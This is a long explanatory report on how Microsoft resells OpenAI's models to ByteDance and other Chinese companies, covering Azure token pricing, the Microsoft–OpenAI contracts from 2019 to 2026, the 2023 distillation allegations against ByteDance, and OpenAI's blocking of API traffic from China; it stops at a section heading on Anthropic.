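# ByteDance as Microsoft's biggest AI customer: the resale of OpenAI's models to Chinese companies

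## ByteDance, Microsoft and OpenAI: who sells what to whom

ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, buys access to OpenAI's AI models from Microsoft. Ford and Hawkins reported in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. They cited unnamed people familiar with the business. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment, and ByteDance did not respond.

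OpenAI does not sell its models to companies in China, and neither does Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Microsoft does sell OpenAI's models to Chinese companies, because its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy there.

### The three companies

ByteDance makes most of its money from Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in China. Its overseas business, which is mainly TikTok, grew from about 25% of revenue in 2024 to more than 30% in the first half of 2026, according to ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology publication The Information. A column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), put ByteDance's revenue at about $200 billion for 2025 and $120 billion for the first half of 2026, slightly more than Meta's in the same six months. ByteDance is not publicly traded, so outsiders depend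 on leaks for numbers like these. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, for example, relied on three people with knowledge of the results. If the revenue figures are roughly right, $1 billion a year is about half a percent of ByteDance's revenue.

ByteDance also develops its own AI. Its chatbot, Doubao, is among the most widely used in China, and it makes the Seedance video models and the Seedream image models. Its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, sells models and computing to other businesses, as Microsoft does through Azure. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, put ByteDance's AI revenue at about $4 billion a year, the most that any Chinese firm had disclosed. That figure is an annual rate, scaled up from revenue over a shorter period. At a meeting for all staff on August 6, 2026,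 ByteDance named AI as one of its three core businesses and conceded that overseas competitors had pulled ahead in large models, according to Caixin's *字节跳动开全员会复盘AI业务进展 称大模型被海外竞对拉开差距* (2026).

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies through Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power and sells access to AI models over the internet. Azure's storefront for models is called Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI's models are the best known ones there, but Foundry also offers models from Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. Customers outside China can also use it to buy access to Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and the Kimi series.

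OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, is both Microsoft's partner and its competitor in selling the same product. When Microsoft said in 2019 that it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to develop its products exclusively on Azure's servers (McLaughlin and Holmes, *Free Rent*). On November 18, 2026, ModelIndex's price tracker, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed OpenAI's newest model at the same price from OpenAI, Azure and Amazon's cloud. A buyer in France or Brazil can choose among these sellers on other grounds, such as which cloud it already uses or where the data goes, but a buyer in Beijing cannot buy from OpenAI itself.

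### Paying by the token

Companies usually buy API access to OpenAI's models on Azure. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The model runs in Microsoft's data centres, and the customer never installs it. For example, when a shopper complains to an online shop about a late parcel, the shop's software sends Azure the complaint, the order history and standing instructions on how to reply. The model generates a reply, and the shop's software shows it to the shopper or acts on it, for instance by issuing a refund.

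Ford and Hawkins reported that Microsoft does not run OpenAI's models on servers inside China. Requests from customers there are processed in data centres abroad, in Singapore for example. Microsoft says it does not use customers' requests or the replies to train the models.

Azure charges for all this by the token, which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains. Azure counts the tokens in both the request and the reply, and charges a higher rate for output. Reasoning models also generate tokens while working through a problem before they answer, and these count as output although they aren't part of the reply. The same message can cost more in one language than in another. A German sentence, for example, may take more tokens than its English equivalent (Briggs, 2025, *Understanding Tokens and Context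 Windows*).

In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on its standard worldwide service. Suppose the shop sends a 3,000-token request, and the model generates 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token reply.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request (input) | 3,000 | $8 | $0.024 |
| Reasoning and reply (output) | 2,000 | $40 | $0.080 |
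| Total | | | $0.104 |

One complaint costs the shop about ten cents. A million a day would cost $104,000 daily, or about $38 million a year. To spend $1 billion a year on requests of this size alone, a company would have to send about 26 million every day.

The actual price per request can be much lower. GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model that Microsoft recommends for high-volume work, costs a quarter as much, or 2.6 cents for the same exchange. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are standing instructions that Azure has already stored from earlier requests, those tokens cost $0.40 per million instead of $8. For some models, customers that can wait up to 24 hours for answers pay half price, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*. Customers with heavy, steady traffic can instead reserve capacity by the month or year. Some options raise the price. For example, a customer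 that wants its data processed only within the Asia-Pacific region pays a fifth more for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Microsoft also warns that actual prices depend on the type of agreement a customer has. Nobody has published ByteDance's terms, so the list price gives only a sense of scale. Dividing ByteDance's reported spending by $8 or $40 would not give a reliable count of the tokens it uses.

### Models, chips and ordinary computing

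Besides API access, Azure rents out AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run models. Microsoft prices these by the hour and offers several Nvidia chips, including the A100, H100 and H200. A customer that rents chips brings its own model and data, and OpenAI need not be involved. The customer can also use the chips to train a new model. API access to a finished model does not provide the hardware for that.

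ByteDance has sought chips in this way from other suppliers. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, wanted a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use, but the banks paused work on it in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

Cloud companies also sell ordinary computing, which includes file storage, databases and virtual machines (shares of a server that customers use like separate computers). They typically charge for these by the hour or the gigabyte, according to Finout's *Azure OpenAI Pricing and FinOps Best Practices*. A video app with hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of this computing, none of which has to involve AI.

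The phrase "AI and cloud services" can cover all of these sales. Suppose one company pays Microsoft $900 million a year for OpenAI's models and $100 million for storage, while another pays $200 million for the models and $800 million for chips and databases. A reporter could truthfully write that each spends $1 billion a year on AI and cloud services, but OpenAI would have much more reason to care about the first company, which spends far more on its models. Few people would worry about the storage, but the second company's chip rental would raise the concern that American hardware is helping a Chinese developer train its own models. That concern is part of the debate over export controls, the US rules that require a government licence to supply certain goods or technology to certain foreign buyers.

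Ford and Hawkins gave no breakdown of ByteDance's $1 billion, but they reported that ByteDance, as an AI customer, was largely using OpenAI models, which suggests that API access is a big part of the total. The Information later reported, in *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*, that a possible extra $500 million would be spent primarily on OpenAI's models. A company can also be an AI customer of Microsoft without using anything from OpenAI, for example by renting chips from Azure or using Meta's models there.

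### Answers and weights

A company with API access gets a model's answers but not its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker for as long as they like, and can train it further for new purposes. The maker cannot switch it off or see what it is doing. By contrast, if Microsoft closed ByteDance's account, ByteDance would keep the answers it had already received but lose the use of the model.

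Some developers release open-weight models, whose numerical weights anyone can download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss-120b, and Azure sells access to it by the token alongside the closed models. Refusing to sell such a model in China makes little practical difference, since a Chinese company can download it. The terms of sale matter a great deal for OpenAI's most capable models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI does not publish their weights.

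The location of the data centre also matters because a model can run only on machines that hold its weights. A server in Beijing running GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore need a copy of those weights. According to Ford and Hawkins, Microsoft keeps OpenAI's models off its Chinese servers under its agreements with OpenAI, because of fears that someone could steal the intellectual property.

Keeping the weights abroad does not protect against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Distillation requires only a large number of answers, which an API customer can collect by sending requests and saving the responses. A customer that trains its own models, as ByteDance does, also has the staff and computing power to train on them. The Information reported that OpenAI has complained to Microsoft about Chinese firms doing this,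 though ChinaTechNews points out that The Information did not accuse ByteDance itself.

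## The contract that lets Microsoft sell OpenAI's models, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI apparently cannot end Microsoft's sales to Chinese companies on its own. Microsoft sells the models under a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own business through 2032, not as OpenAI's agent. It signs up the customers, runs the models and sends the bills itself. Unless the contract has an unpublished exception, OpenAI would need Microsoft's consent to shorten the licence or exclude a country from it.

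Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the contracts. The public record consists mainly of their announcements, a British regulator's decision and documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Several of the terms depend on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI (2019) described as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert.

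| Agreement | Microsoft's right | Exclusive? | Lasts until | Who pays a revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | To commercialise OpenAI's technology as "preferred partner" | Microsoft alone responsible for sales | Unknown | Unknown |
| January 2023 | To sell the models on Azure and use them in its own products | Yes, but OpenAI may sell too | 2030 | Each pays the other |
| October 2025 | The same | Yes, until AGI | 2032 | Sharing continues until AGI |
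| April 2026 | The same | No | 2032 | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |

### From preferred partner to licence holder

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. It planned to license some of its pre-AGI technologies, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for bringing them to market, because building a product to raise money would have meant changing its focus. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". By his account, OpenAI could have held back any model it did not want Microsoft to sell.

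Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, later examined the contracts to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. According to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2019 agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising new technologies from the partnership. This is compatible with what Brockman said, because OpenAI may have been free to decide whether to license a technology, even if Microsoft was then responsible for selling it. OpenAI gained some right to commercialise the technology itself in March 2021, when Microsoft made a second investment. The regulator blacked out the details at the companies' request.

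Microsoft saw early on that the deal could earn it more through its Azure business than through its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI had capped investors' profits, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in a July 2019 email that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email among the court documents from Musk's lawsuit.

In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) announced that the new agreement let each company "independently commercialize" the technology. Microsoft could put the models into its own software and sell access to them through the Azure OpenAI Service. OpenAI sold access through its own API, which also ran on Azure (OpenAI, 2023). The agreement had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030.

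The Competition and Markets Authority called Microsoft's licence exclusive. Third parties such as Amazon could not get a licence of their own, but OpenAI had kept identical rights for itself, so both companies sold the models. OpenAI also kept sole rights to certain technology, including some related to AGI. The agreement required each company to pay the other a share of the revenue it earned from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft (2025) confirmed in January 2025 that these terms would continue to 2030, although it gave OpenAI more freedom to get computing power elsewhere.

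### October 2025: two more years for Microsoft

OpenAI then wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose besides profit. It needed Microsoft's approval. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI's major decisions covered the change, GeekWire reported. That gave Microsoft a strong position in the negotiations, which extended its licence.

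Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI had previously excluded some AGI technology from the licence, so Microsoft might have lost access to the most valuable models once OpenAI reached AGI. An independent panel must now verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. If the panel confirms the claim, Microsoft will lose its exclusivity but can keep using the models.

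Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were shorter, lasting until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. But the companies did not count model weights or the code for running models as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to those. It can therefore run the models in its own data centres for its own customers. ByteDance's account is with Microsoft, so OpenAI cannot close it itself.

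OpenAI was able to restructure, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In return, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft held about 27% of the restructured company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI was still a licensor to Microsoft.

### April 2026: other sellers may join

The exclusivity soon conflicted with OpenAI's plans with Amazon. In February 2026 the two companies announced that Amazon's cloud would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm. Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on April 27.

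Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that Microsoft was giving up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI would pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. OpenAI (2026) confirmed the main points:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
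- OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud. They will still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before, up to a total cap. These payments no longer depend on whether it reaches AGI.
- Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

OpenAI did not give the percentage or the cap. The 20% figure comes from press reports. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers*, which draws on research by the data firm PitchBook, put the cap at $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue.

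Microsoft kept its own right to sell OpenAI's models when it lost exclusivity. It can no longer stop Amazon and other clouds from selling them, which matters a great deal to a customer who wants a choice of supplier but changes very little for the sales to ByteDance. OpenAI can add as many sellers as it likes, but under the published terms it cannot remove Microsoft until the licence ends.

### What Microsoft used to pay OpenAI

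Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of its Azure sales before April 2026. Microsoft wrote in January 2025 that the revenue-sharing agreements "flow both ways", and the Competition and Markets Authority described them as mutual. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue.

The rate is less certain, because neither company has confirmed it. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Zitron quoted a report by The Verge, based on sources familiar with the arrangement, that Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of its revenue from the Azure OpenAI Service. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cited a TechCrunch report that the share was roughly 20% and also applied to revenue from Bing.

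According to leaked documents that Zitron saw, Microsoft received $493.8 million from OpenAI under the revenue share in 2024. That would be 20% of about $2.5 billion, but the Competition and Markets Authority put OpenAI's revenue at about $3.5 billion, 20% of which is $700 million. The Decoder explained that the leaked payments were net, meaning that Microsoft had already subtracted what it owed OpenAI. If so, Microsoft owed about $206 million for 2024, which at 20% implies roughly $1 billion of sales from Azure and Bing. This calculation assumes a 20% rate in both directions, so it can't confirm that rate, but it shows that payments from Microsoft to OpenAI could account for the gap.

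### Who gets ByteDance's $1 billion

Suppose ByteDance spends $1 billion in a year on OpenAI's models through Azure. This is a simplification, because the reported $1 billion also covers other services. Suppose also that Microsoft's old payment rate was the reported 20%.

| | Before the April 2026 change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance pays Microsoft | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Microsoft pays OpenAI (assumed rate: 20%) | $200 million | $0 |
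| Microsoft keeps | $800 million | $1 billion |

The amount Microsoft keeps is revenue, not profit, because Microsoft also has to pay for the computers that run the models. If the old rate was actually 10%, OpenAI used to get $100 million instead of $200 million. The zero in the last column is the same at any assumed rate, but it relies on OpenAI's announcement that the payments have ended and on there being no undisclosed payment for these sales.

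OpenAI would earn much more from a direct sale. If it sold a customer $1 billion of API access, it would owe Microsoft $200 million at the reported rate and keep $800 million, less the cost of computing. So in most countries, OpenAI has a strong reason to want customers to buy from it rather than through Azure. But under its present policy it doesn't sell directly in China, so ByteDance's payments to Microsoft don't reduce OpenAI's direct sales.

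In this example, an end to ByteDance's purchases would have cost OpenAI about $200 million a year under the old terms. Under the amendment, OpenAI would lose nothing directly, while Microsoft would lose the full $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI still bears the risk of distillation but no longer gets a share of the revenue, so it has a stronger financial reason to want the sales to end. This does not show that money is why OpenAI has complained to Microsoft about copying by Chinese firms.

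OpenAI still had good reasons to accept the new terms. PitchBook estimated that the cap on its own payments would save OpenAI between $70 billion and $97 billion, according to Morningstar. Losing $200 million a year from one Microsoft customer is small by comparison, and the new terms also let OpenAI sell through Amazon.

### Who decides about China

Microsoft and OpenAI's main announcements about their partnership, from 2019 to April 2026, do not mention China or limit the countries where Microsoft may find customers. The evidence that Microsoft decides for itself where it sells the models comes from journalists. Ford and Hawkins reported this in June 2026 but did not quote a contract clause. ChinaTechNews, summarising The Information's article of November 2026, also wrote that Microsoft does not apply OpenAI's restrictions on Chinese companies.

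In its March 2025 decision, the Competition and Markets Authority wrote that the contracts let both companies commercialise the technology "subject to several restrictions", but it redacted most of its description of those restrictions. One sentence begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models", and the rest is blacked out. The missing words could be about releasing the weights, about certain places or customers, or about something else. Even the full text might not settle what applies today, because the decision predates the two most recent agreements.

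At least one restriction, the ban on Chinese servers that Ford and Hawkins reported, concerns China, so the two companies evidently considered the country when they negotiated. If the reporting is right, they agreed on where the models may run and left Microsoft free to choose who may use them from abroad.

OpenAI's behaviour fits this reading, because a company that could veto Microsoft's Chinese customers would have little need to complain in private about what they were doing. OpenAI may also have a contractual right that it would rather not enforce against a partner it depends on. In a document for investors that CNBC saw in March 2026, OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their commercial partnership, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. An OpenAI spokesperson called the warning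 a standard legal risk factor. But no one has reported such a right, and the simpler explanation is that OpenAI does not have one.

OpenAI could ask for one the next time the two companies renegotiate, which they have done twice since the autumn of 2025. It would have to compensate Microsoft for losing a customer that reportedly spends more than $1 billion a year, money that Microsoft no longer has to share with OpenAI.

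## ByteDance becomes a large buyer, 2023 and 2024

Microsoft's sales to ByteDance were already large and in dispute more than two years before Bloomberg's June 2026 report. In December 2023 The Verge, an American technology news site, reported that ByteDance was using OpenAI's models to develop a competing model. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account, but most of ByteDance's use ran through Azure. By March 2024 TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models.

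### Project Seed

ByteDance came late to generative AI. It launched Doubao in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. By then Chinese companies and research institutes had released at least 130 large language models, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, later warned employees that being slow and inefficient would make the company a "mediocre organization", Fortune (2024) reported.

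Project Seed was ByteDance's internal name for its effort to build its own large language model. The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account after it used GPT* (2023) accused the company of violating Microsoft's and OpenAI's developer licences by training the model on data generated by GPT. According to AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI's API to Build Rival Models*, The Verge had obtained messages from Lark, ByteDance's workplace chat software, in which employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence. ByteDance allegedly used OpenAI's technology for almost the whole project, including training and evaluation, and regularly hit the limit of its API access.

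The practice The Verge described is called distillation. It appeals to a company in a hurry because a model like GPT-4 can quickly generate large numbers of example answers that people would take a long time to write. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Microsoft had a similar rule.

Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reported that ByteDance denied breaking the terms. The company told the South China Morning Post, however, that a small group of its engineers had used GPT through OpenAI's API in early 2023 for an experimental model that it never meant to launch. It said this work stopped in April 2023, when it banned adding GPT's text to the training data for its own models. It also told AI Business that it checked samples of its labelled data for similarity to OpenAI's output, in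 case the people labelling it were passing off GPT's answers as their own.

TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023), summarising a Chinese report by Caixin, also reported that ByteDance admitted using GPT-generated data for annotation and said it had removed the data around mid-2023.

Both sides agreed that ByteDance had used some GPT output to develop its models. They disagreed about how much, for how long and whether it broke the rules. The two dates in ByteDance's answer are compatible, since it could have stopped adding the data in April and finished removing it a few months later. But deleting text from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the developer has to retrain the model without that text. ByteDance's assurance that it never launched the experimental model therefore matters more than the deletion,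 and outsiders had no way to check it.

ByteDance also said that its engineers still used GPT "to a very limited extent" for testing, such as comparing benchmark scores. This is very different from training a model on GPT's answers, but testing is part of developing a model, and a strict reading of OpenAI's terms could have covered it.

### OpenAI suspends the account and Microsoft keeps selling

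On the day of The Verge's report, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix called ByteDance's use of the API "minimal" but said OpenAI had suspended the account while it investigated. If OpenAI found a violation, it would either ask ByteDance to make changes or permanently close the account. OpenAI does not appear to have announced how the investigation ended.

The descriptions of ByteDance's use as "minimal" and as repeatedly reaching its limits probably refer to different accounts, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Felix was talking about purchases from OpenAI itself, while TechNode reported that ByteDance did most of its GPT work through Azure. OpenAI had suspended the smaller account, and the larger one was with Microsoft.

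The following Tuesday, a ByteDance spokesperson told CNN's Laura He that "ByteDance is licensed by Microsoft to use the GPT APIs" (*TikTok parent ByteDance says it's using OpenAI technology*). The Verge had asked Microsoft whether it would suspend ByteDance too, and Microsoft does not appear to have answered publicly. TikTok's payments in March 2024 show that Microsoft was selling to at least part of the company three months later. Microsoft may have taken no action, or it may have restricted the engineers on Project Seed but not TikTok, since a company of that size can hold many separate accounts.

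The episode was an early sign that OpenAI could do little about Microsoft's customers. Suspending ByteDance cost OpenAI little revenue, because ByteDance was buying little from it directly. The Information wrote in 2024 that many other OpenAI customers used its technology to develop competing AI, and that OpenAI did not appear to enforce its rules. It suggested this might be because OpenAI itself faced accusations of violating intellectual property in training its models. Siegler quoted the passage in *TikTokward*, a commentary on the technology site Spyglass.

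### GPT in ByteDance's apps abroad

ByteDance also used OpenAI's models for ordinary commercial purposes. It told AI Business in December 2023 that it used GPT "to power products and features in non-China markets" and its own model for Doubao, which was available only in China. Over the next few months, journalists identified several of the overseas products that used GPT.

Forbes reported in January 2024 that ByteDance had quietly launched three AI apps within the previous three months, all running at least partly on OpenAI's technology under an Azure licence. One was Cici AI, a chatbot from the ByteDance subsidiary Spring (SG) that could also generate images. These details come from 404 Media's *4chan Is Using TikTok Owner ByteDance's Hidden AI App to Generate Porn*, which is mainly about misuse of Cici's image generator.

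Another was the overseas version of Coze, a ByteDance platform for building and using chatbots. Its users could choose between several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. At first ByteDance paid the API fees and let people use the models for free. The fees rose as more people signed up, and in July 2024 ByteDance introduced paid plans, according to Landian News' *ByteDance's AI Platform Coze Introduces Paid Plans Abroad*. Free users could then send GPT-4o up to five messages a day. For $39 a month they could send 500 a day, or about a quarter of a cent per message if they used the full allowance. Landian News described the fees as payments to Google and OpenAI and didn't mention Azure. But ByteDance's own OpenAI account had been suspended in December 2023, so it more likely bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

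TikTok began testing search results generated by ChatGPT in May 2024. Tubefilter's *TikTok is testing AI-generated search results from ChatGPT* (2024), citing The Verge, reported that they appeared on some results pages as a menu users could expand. TikTok had not said whether it would offer the results to everyone.

These products give a good idea of what ByteDance was buying, but they do not explain the size of the bill. Reports of the search test appeared two months after the March payments, and nobody has published how many requests Cici or Coze generated. TikTok may also have used the models in ways its users never saw.

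### Nearly $20 million a month

In July 2024, The Information's *TikTok Spending Drove Microsoft's Booming AI Business* reported that, as of March, TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models. This was close to 25% of Microsoft's revenue from selling them, which was then on pace for $1 billion a year. The figures came from one person who had seen internal financial documents.

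At $20 million a month, TikTok's payments came to $240 million a year. If that was exactly a quarter of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, those sales came to $80 million a month, or $960 million a year. The Information reported total sales of $83 million a month, which makes TikTok's share 24%. The table uses that total and rounds TikTok's monthly payments up to $20 million.

| | Per month, March 2024 | Annual rate | Share |
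|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $20 million | $240 million | 24% |
| All other customers | $63 million | $760 million | 76% |
| Total | $83 million | $1 billion | 100% |

The numbers are consistent with each other, but that is weak confirmation because they all came from the same person. The total has some support from the estimate in Zitron's leaked documents, which is also roughly $1 billion for 2024 but includes Bing. No comparable evidence supports TikTok's share of the total.

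TikTok could have paid much more or much less in the months after March. DCD, a trade publication about data centres, noted in *TikTok spent $20m a month on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service* that TikTok's spending by the time of the report was unknown. DCD referred only to TikTok, so it is unclear whether the $20 million included Cici, Coze and ByteDance's other businesses. If those had separate accounts, ByteDance as a whole was spending more.

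Some coverage greatly overstated TikTok's share. Roth wrote in *TikTok is one of Microsoft's biggest AI cloud computing customers*, a short article for The Verge, that the payments were nearly a quarter of the revenue of Microsoft's cloud division, which took in more than $100 billion a year. TikTok accounted for about a quarter of the revenue from one new product within that division.

The sum was still unusually large for that product, since TikTok alone paid Microsoft about a third as much as all the service's other customers combined. The other large buyers that The Information named were Walmart, the American retailer; Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax; and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Walmart said it was using the technology to personalise shopping suggestions. G42, which had its own partnership with OpenAI to develop AI for the Middle East, had spent millions of dollars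 a month.

At the reported revenue share of 20%, Microsoft would have owed OpenAI about $4 million a month from TikTok's payments. Those payments came to $240 million at an annual rate, about a quarter of the $1 billion a year that Ford and Hawkins reported in 2026, although the later figure also covers other cloud services.

### Microsoft's largest customer builds its own models

If TikTok had stopped buying in March 2024, Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models would have dropped from an annual rate of $1 billion to about $760 million. The Information saw a real chance that TikTok would stop, because its owner, ByteDance, wanted to develop text and image software to rival OpenAI's and could switch to it once it was ready.

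ByteDance's models were improving, and it was selling them cheaply. In May 2024 its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, priced Doubao at 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 input tokens, or about 11 US cents per million. Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena With Doubao* (2024) reported that this was 99.8% cheaper than GPT-4, which implies GPT-4 cost about $55 per million. ByteDance had already built its own AI into more than 50 of its apps, including Douyin, and the Doubao chatbot had 26 million monthly users.

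A 99.8% discount would cut a $20 million bill to $40,000, but ByteDance would have saved less than that by switching to Doubao. It may have been using cheaper OpenAI models than GPT-4, and running Doubao would have used computing power whatever price ByteDance charged others. Still, the price gap was wide enough to give ByteDance a strong reason to switch once Doubao's answers were good enough for its products abroad.

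Microsoft could also have lost the business because of American politics. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that gave ByteDance about nine months to sell TikTok's American operations or face a ban. ByteDance challenged the law in court. Siegler doubted that a government willing to ban TikTok over its ties to China would let Microsoft keep selling TikTok tens of millions of dollars of AI a month.

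Siegler went further, incorrectly writing that ByteDance had confirmed it was spending so much partly to help train its own models. ByteDance had admitted only to an early experiment, which it said it had ended, and to limited use in testing. Neither would explain $20 million a month, and the published part of The Information's evidence covers what TikTok paid, with no breakdown by use.

Microsoft had a conflict of interest regardless of what TikTok was doing with the models. Its terms prohibited customers from using them to build competing AI, and the customer that The Verge had accused of doing so now accounted for about a quarter of Microsoft's sales of the models. Strict enforcement could have cost Microsoft $240 million a year. There is no evidence that this influenced how it treated ByteDance, but a supplier with many small customers would have found it easier to enforce its terms strictly.

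Microsoft as a whole could have absorbed the loss of ByteDance as a customer. It also took a share of OpenAI's direct sales to businesses, which overtook Azure's sales of the same models in 2024, and it earned billions of dollars a year, at thin margins, by renting servers to OpenAI. ByteDance kept developing Doubao but was still buying from Microsoft in 2026.

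## OpenAI and Anthropic keep out of China and Microsoft sells, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account in December 2023 and began blocking API requests from all of China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its services, wherever they operate. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to companies in China from data centres abroad, though it stopped selling them to individuals there in October 2024.

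### OpenAI blocks requests from China

In June 2024 developers in China posted screenshots of memos in which OpenAI warned that it would soon block their access. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that a spokeswoman confirmed OpenAI was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support. The measures were due to start on July 9 and would also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

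OpenAI's services were already officially unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong. People there used virtual private networks to reach ChatGPT, and developers sent their requests through proxies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. A proxy is a server that passes on other people's requests, so if a developer in Shenzhen uses one in Tokyo, OpenAI receives the request from a Japanese internet address. OpenAI can find and block some of these servers, but new ones can replace them, so the measures made access less reliable but not impossible.

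OpenAI did not explain its decision, which came as the US government was trying to limit China's access to advanced AI. Chinese competitors quickly tried to win over the developers who were about to lose access. Zhipu AI, a Beijing AI company, announced a "special house-moving plan" to help them switch to Chinese models, and others offered discounts or free use.

In June 2026, OpenAI supported API access in Singapore and Taiwan but not in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. OpenAI may suspend customers who use its API from an unsupported place or offer access to it there. So a company in Singapore would break the rules if it put GPT into an app for people in Shanghai. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a card or account from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. These rules apply regardless of who owns the customer.

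### Microsoft limits its sales to companies

Microsoft told the South China Morning Post in June 2024 that nothing had changed for its customers in Hong Kong, where it had offered OpenAI's models to businesses since March 2023. The models ran in data centres outside Hong Kong. "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions," Microsoft added. In July it told the payments news site PYMNTS that eligible customers in China would also keep their access, through models in other regions, according to a summary by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site.

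Three months later, on October 21, 2024, Microsoft closed individuals' subscriptions to OpenAI's models in mainland China after seven days' notice, MLex reported in *Microsoft to terminate Azure OpenAI service for individual developers in China* (2024). Microsoft wrote in its email that only enterprise customers could subscribe "due to local regulatory requirements," according to Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*.

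Since OpenAI's block in July, Azure had been the only way for people on the mainland to use OpenAI's models without breaking the rules, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Individual developers now lost that access, but ByteDance kept it as an enterprise customer.

According to The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft’s biggest AI customer*, Microsoft still sold only to established companies in 2026, and it cited this limit and its automated monitoring when Bloomberg asked about Chinese firms copying the models. The limit helps Microsoft know who its customers are, but it excludes the people least able to copy a model on a large scale. Few lone developers have the staff and computing power to train a competitor to GPT, while ByteDance has plenty of both.

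### Anthropic's ownership rule

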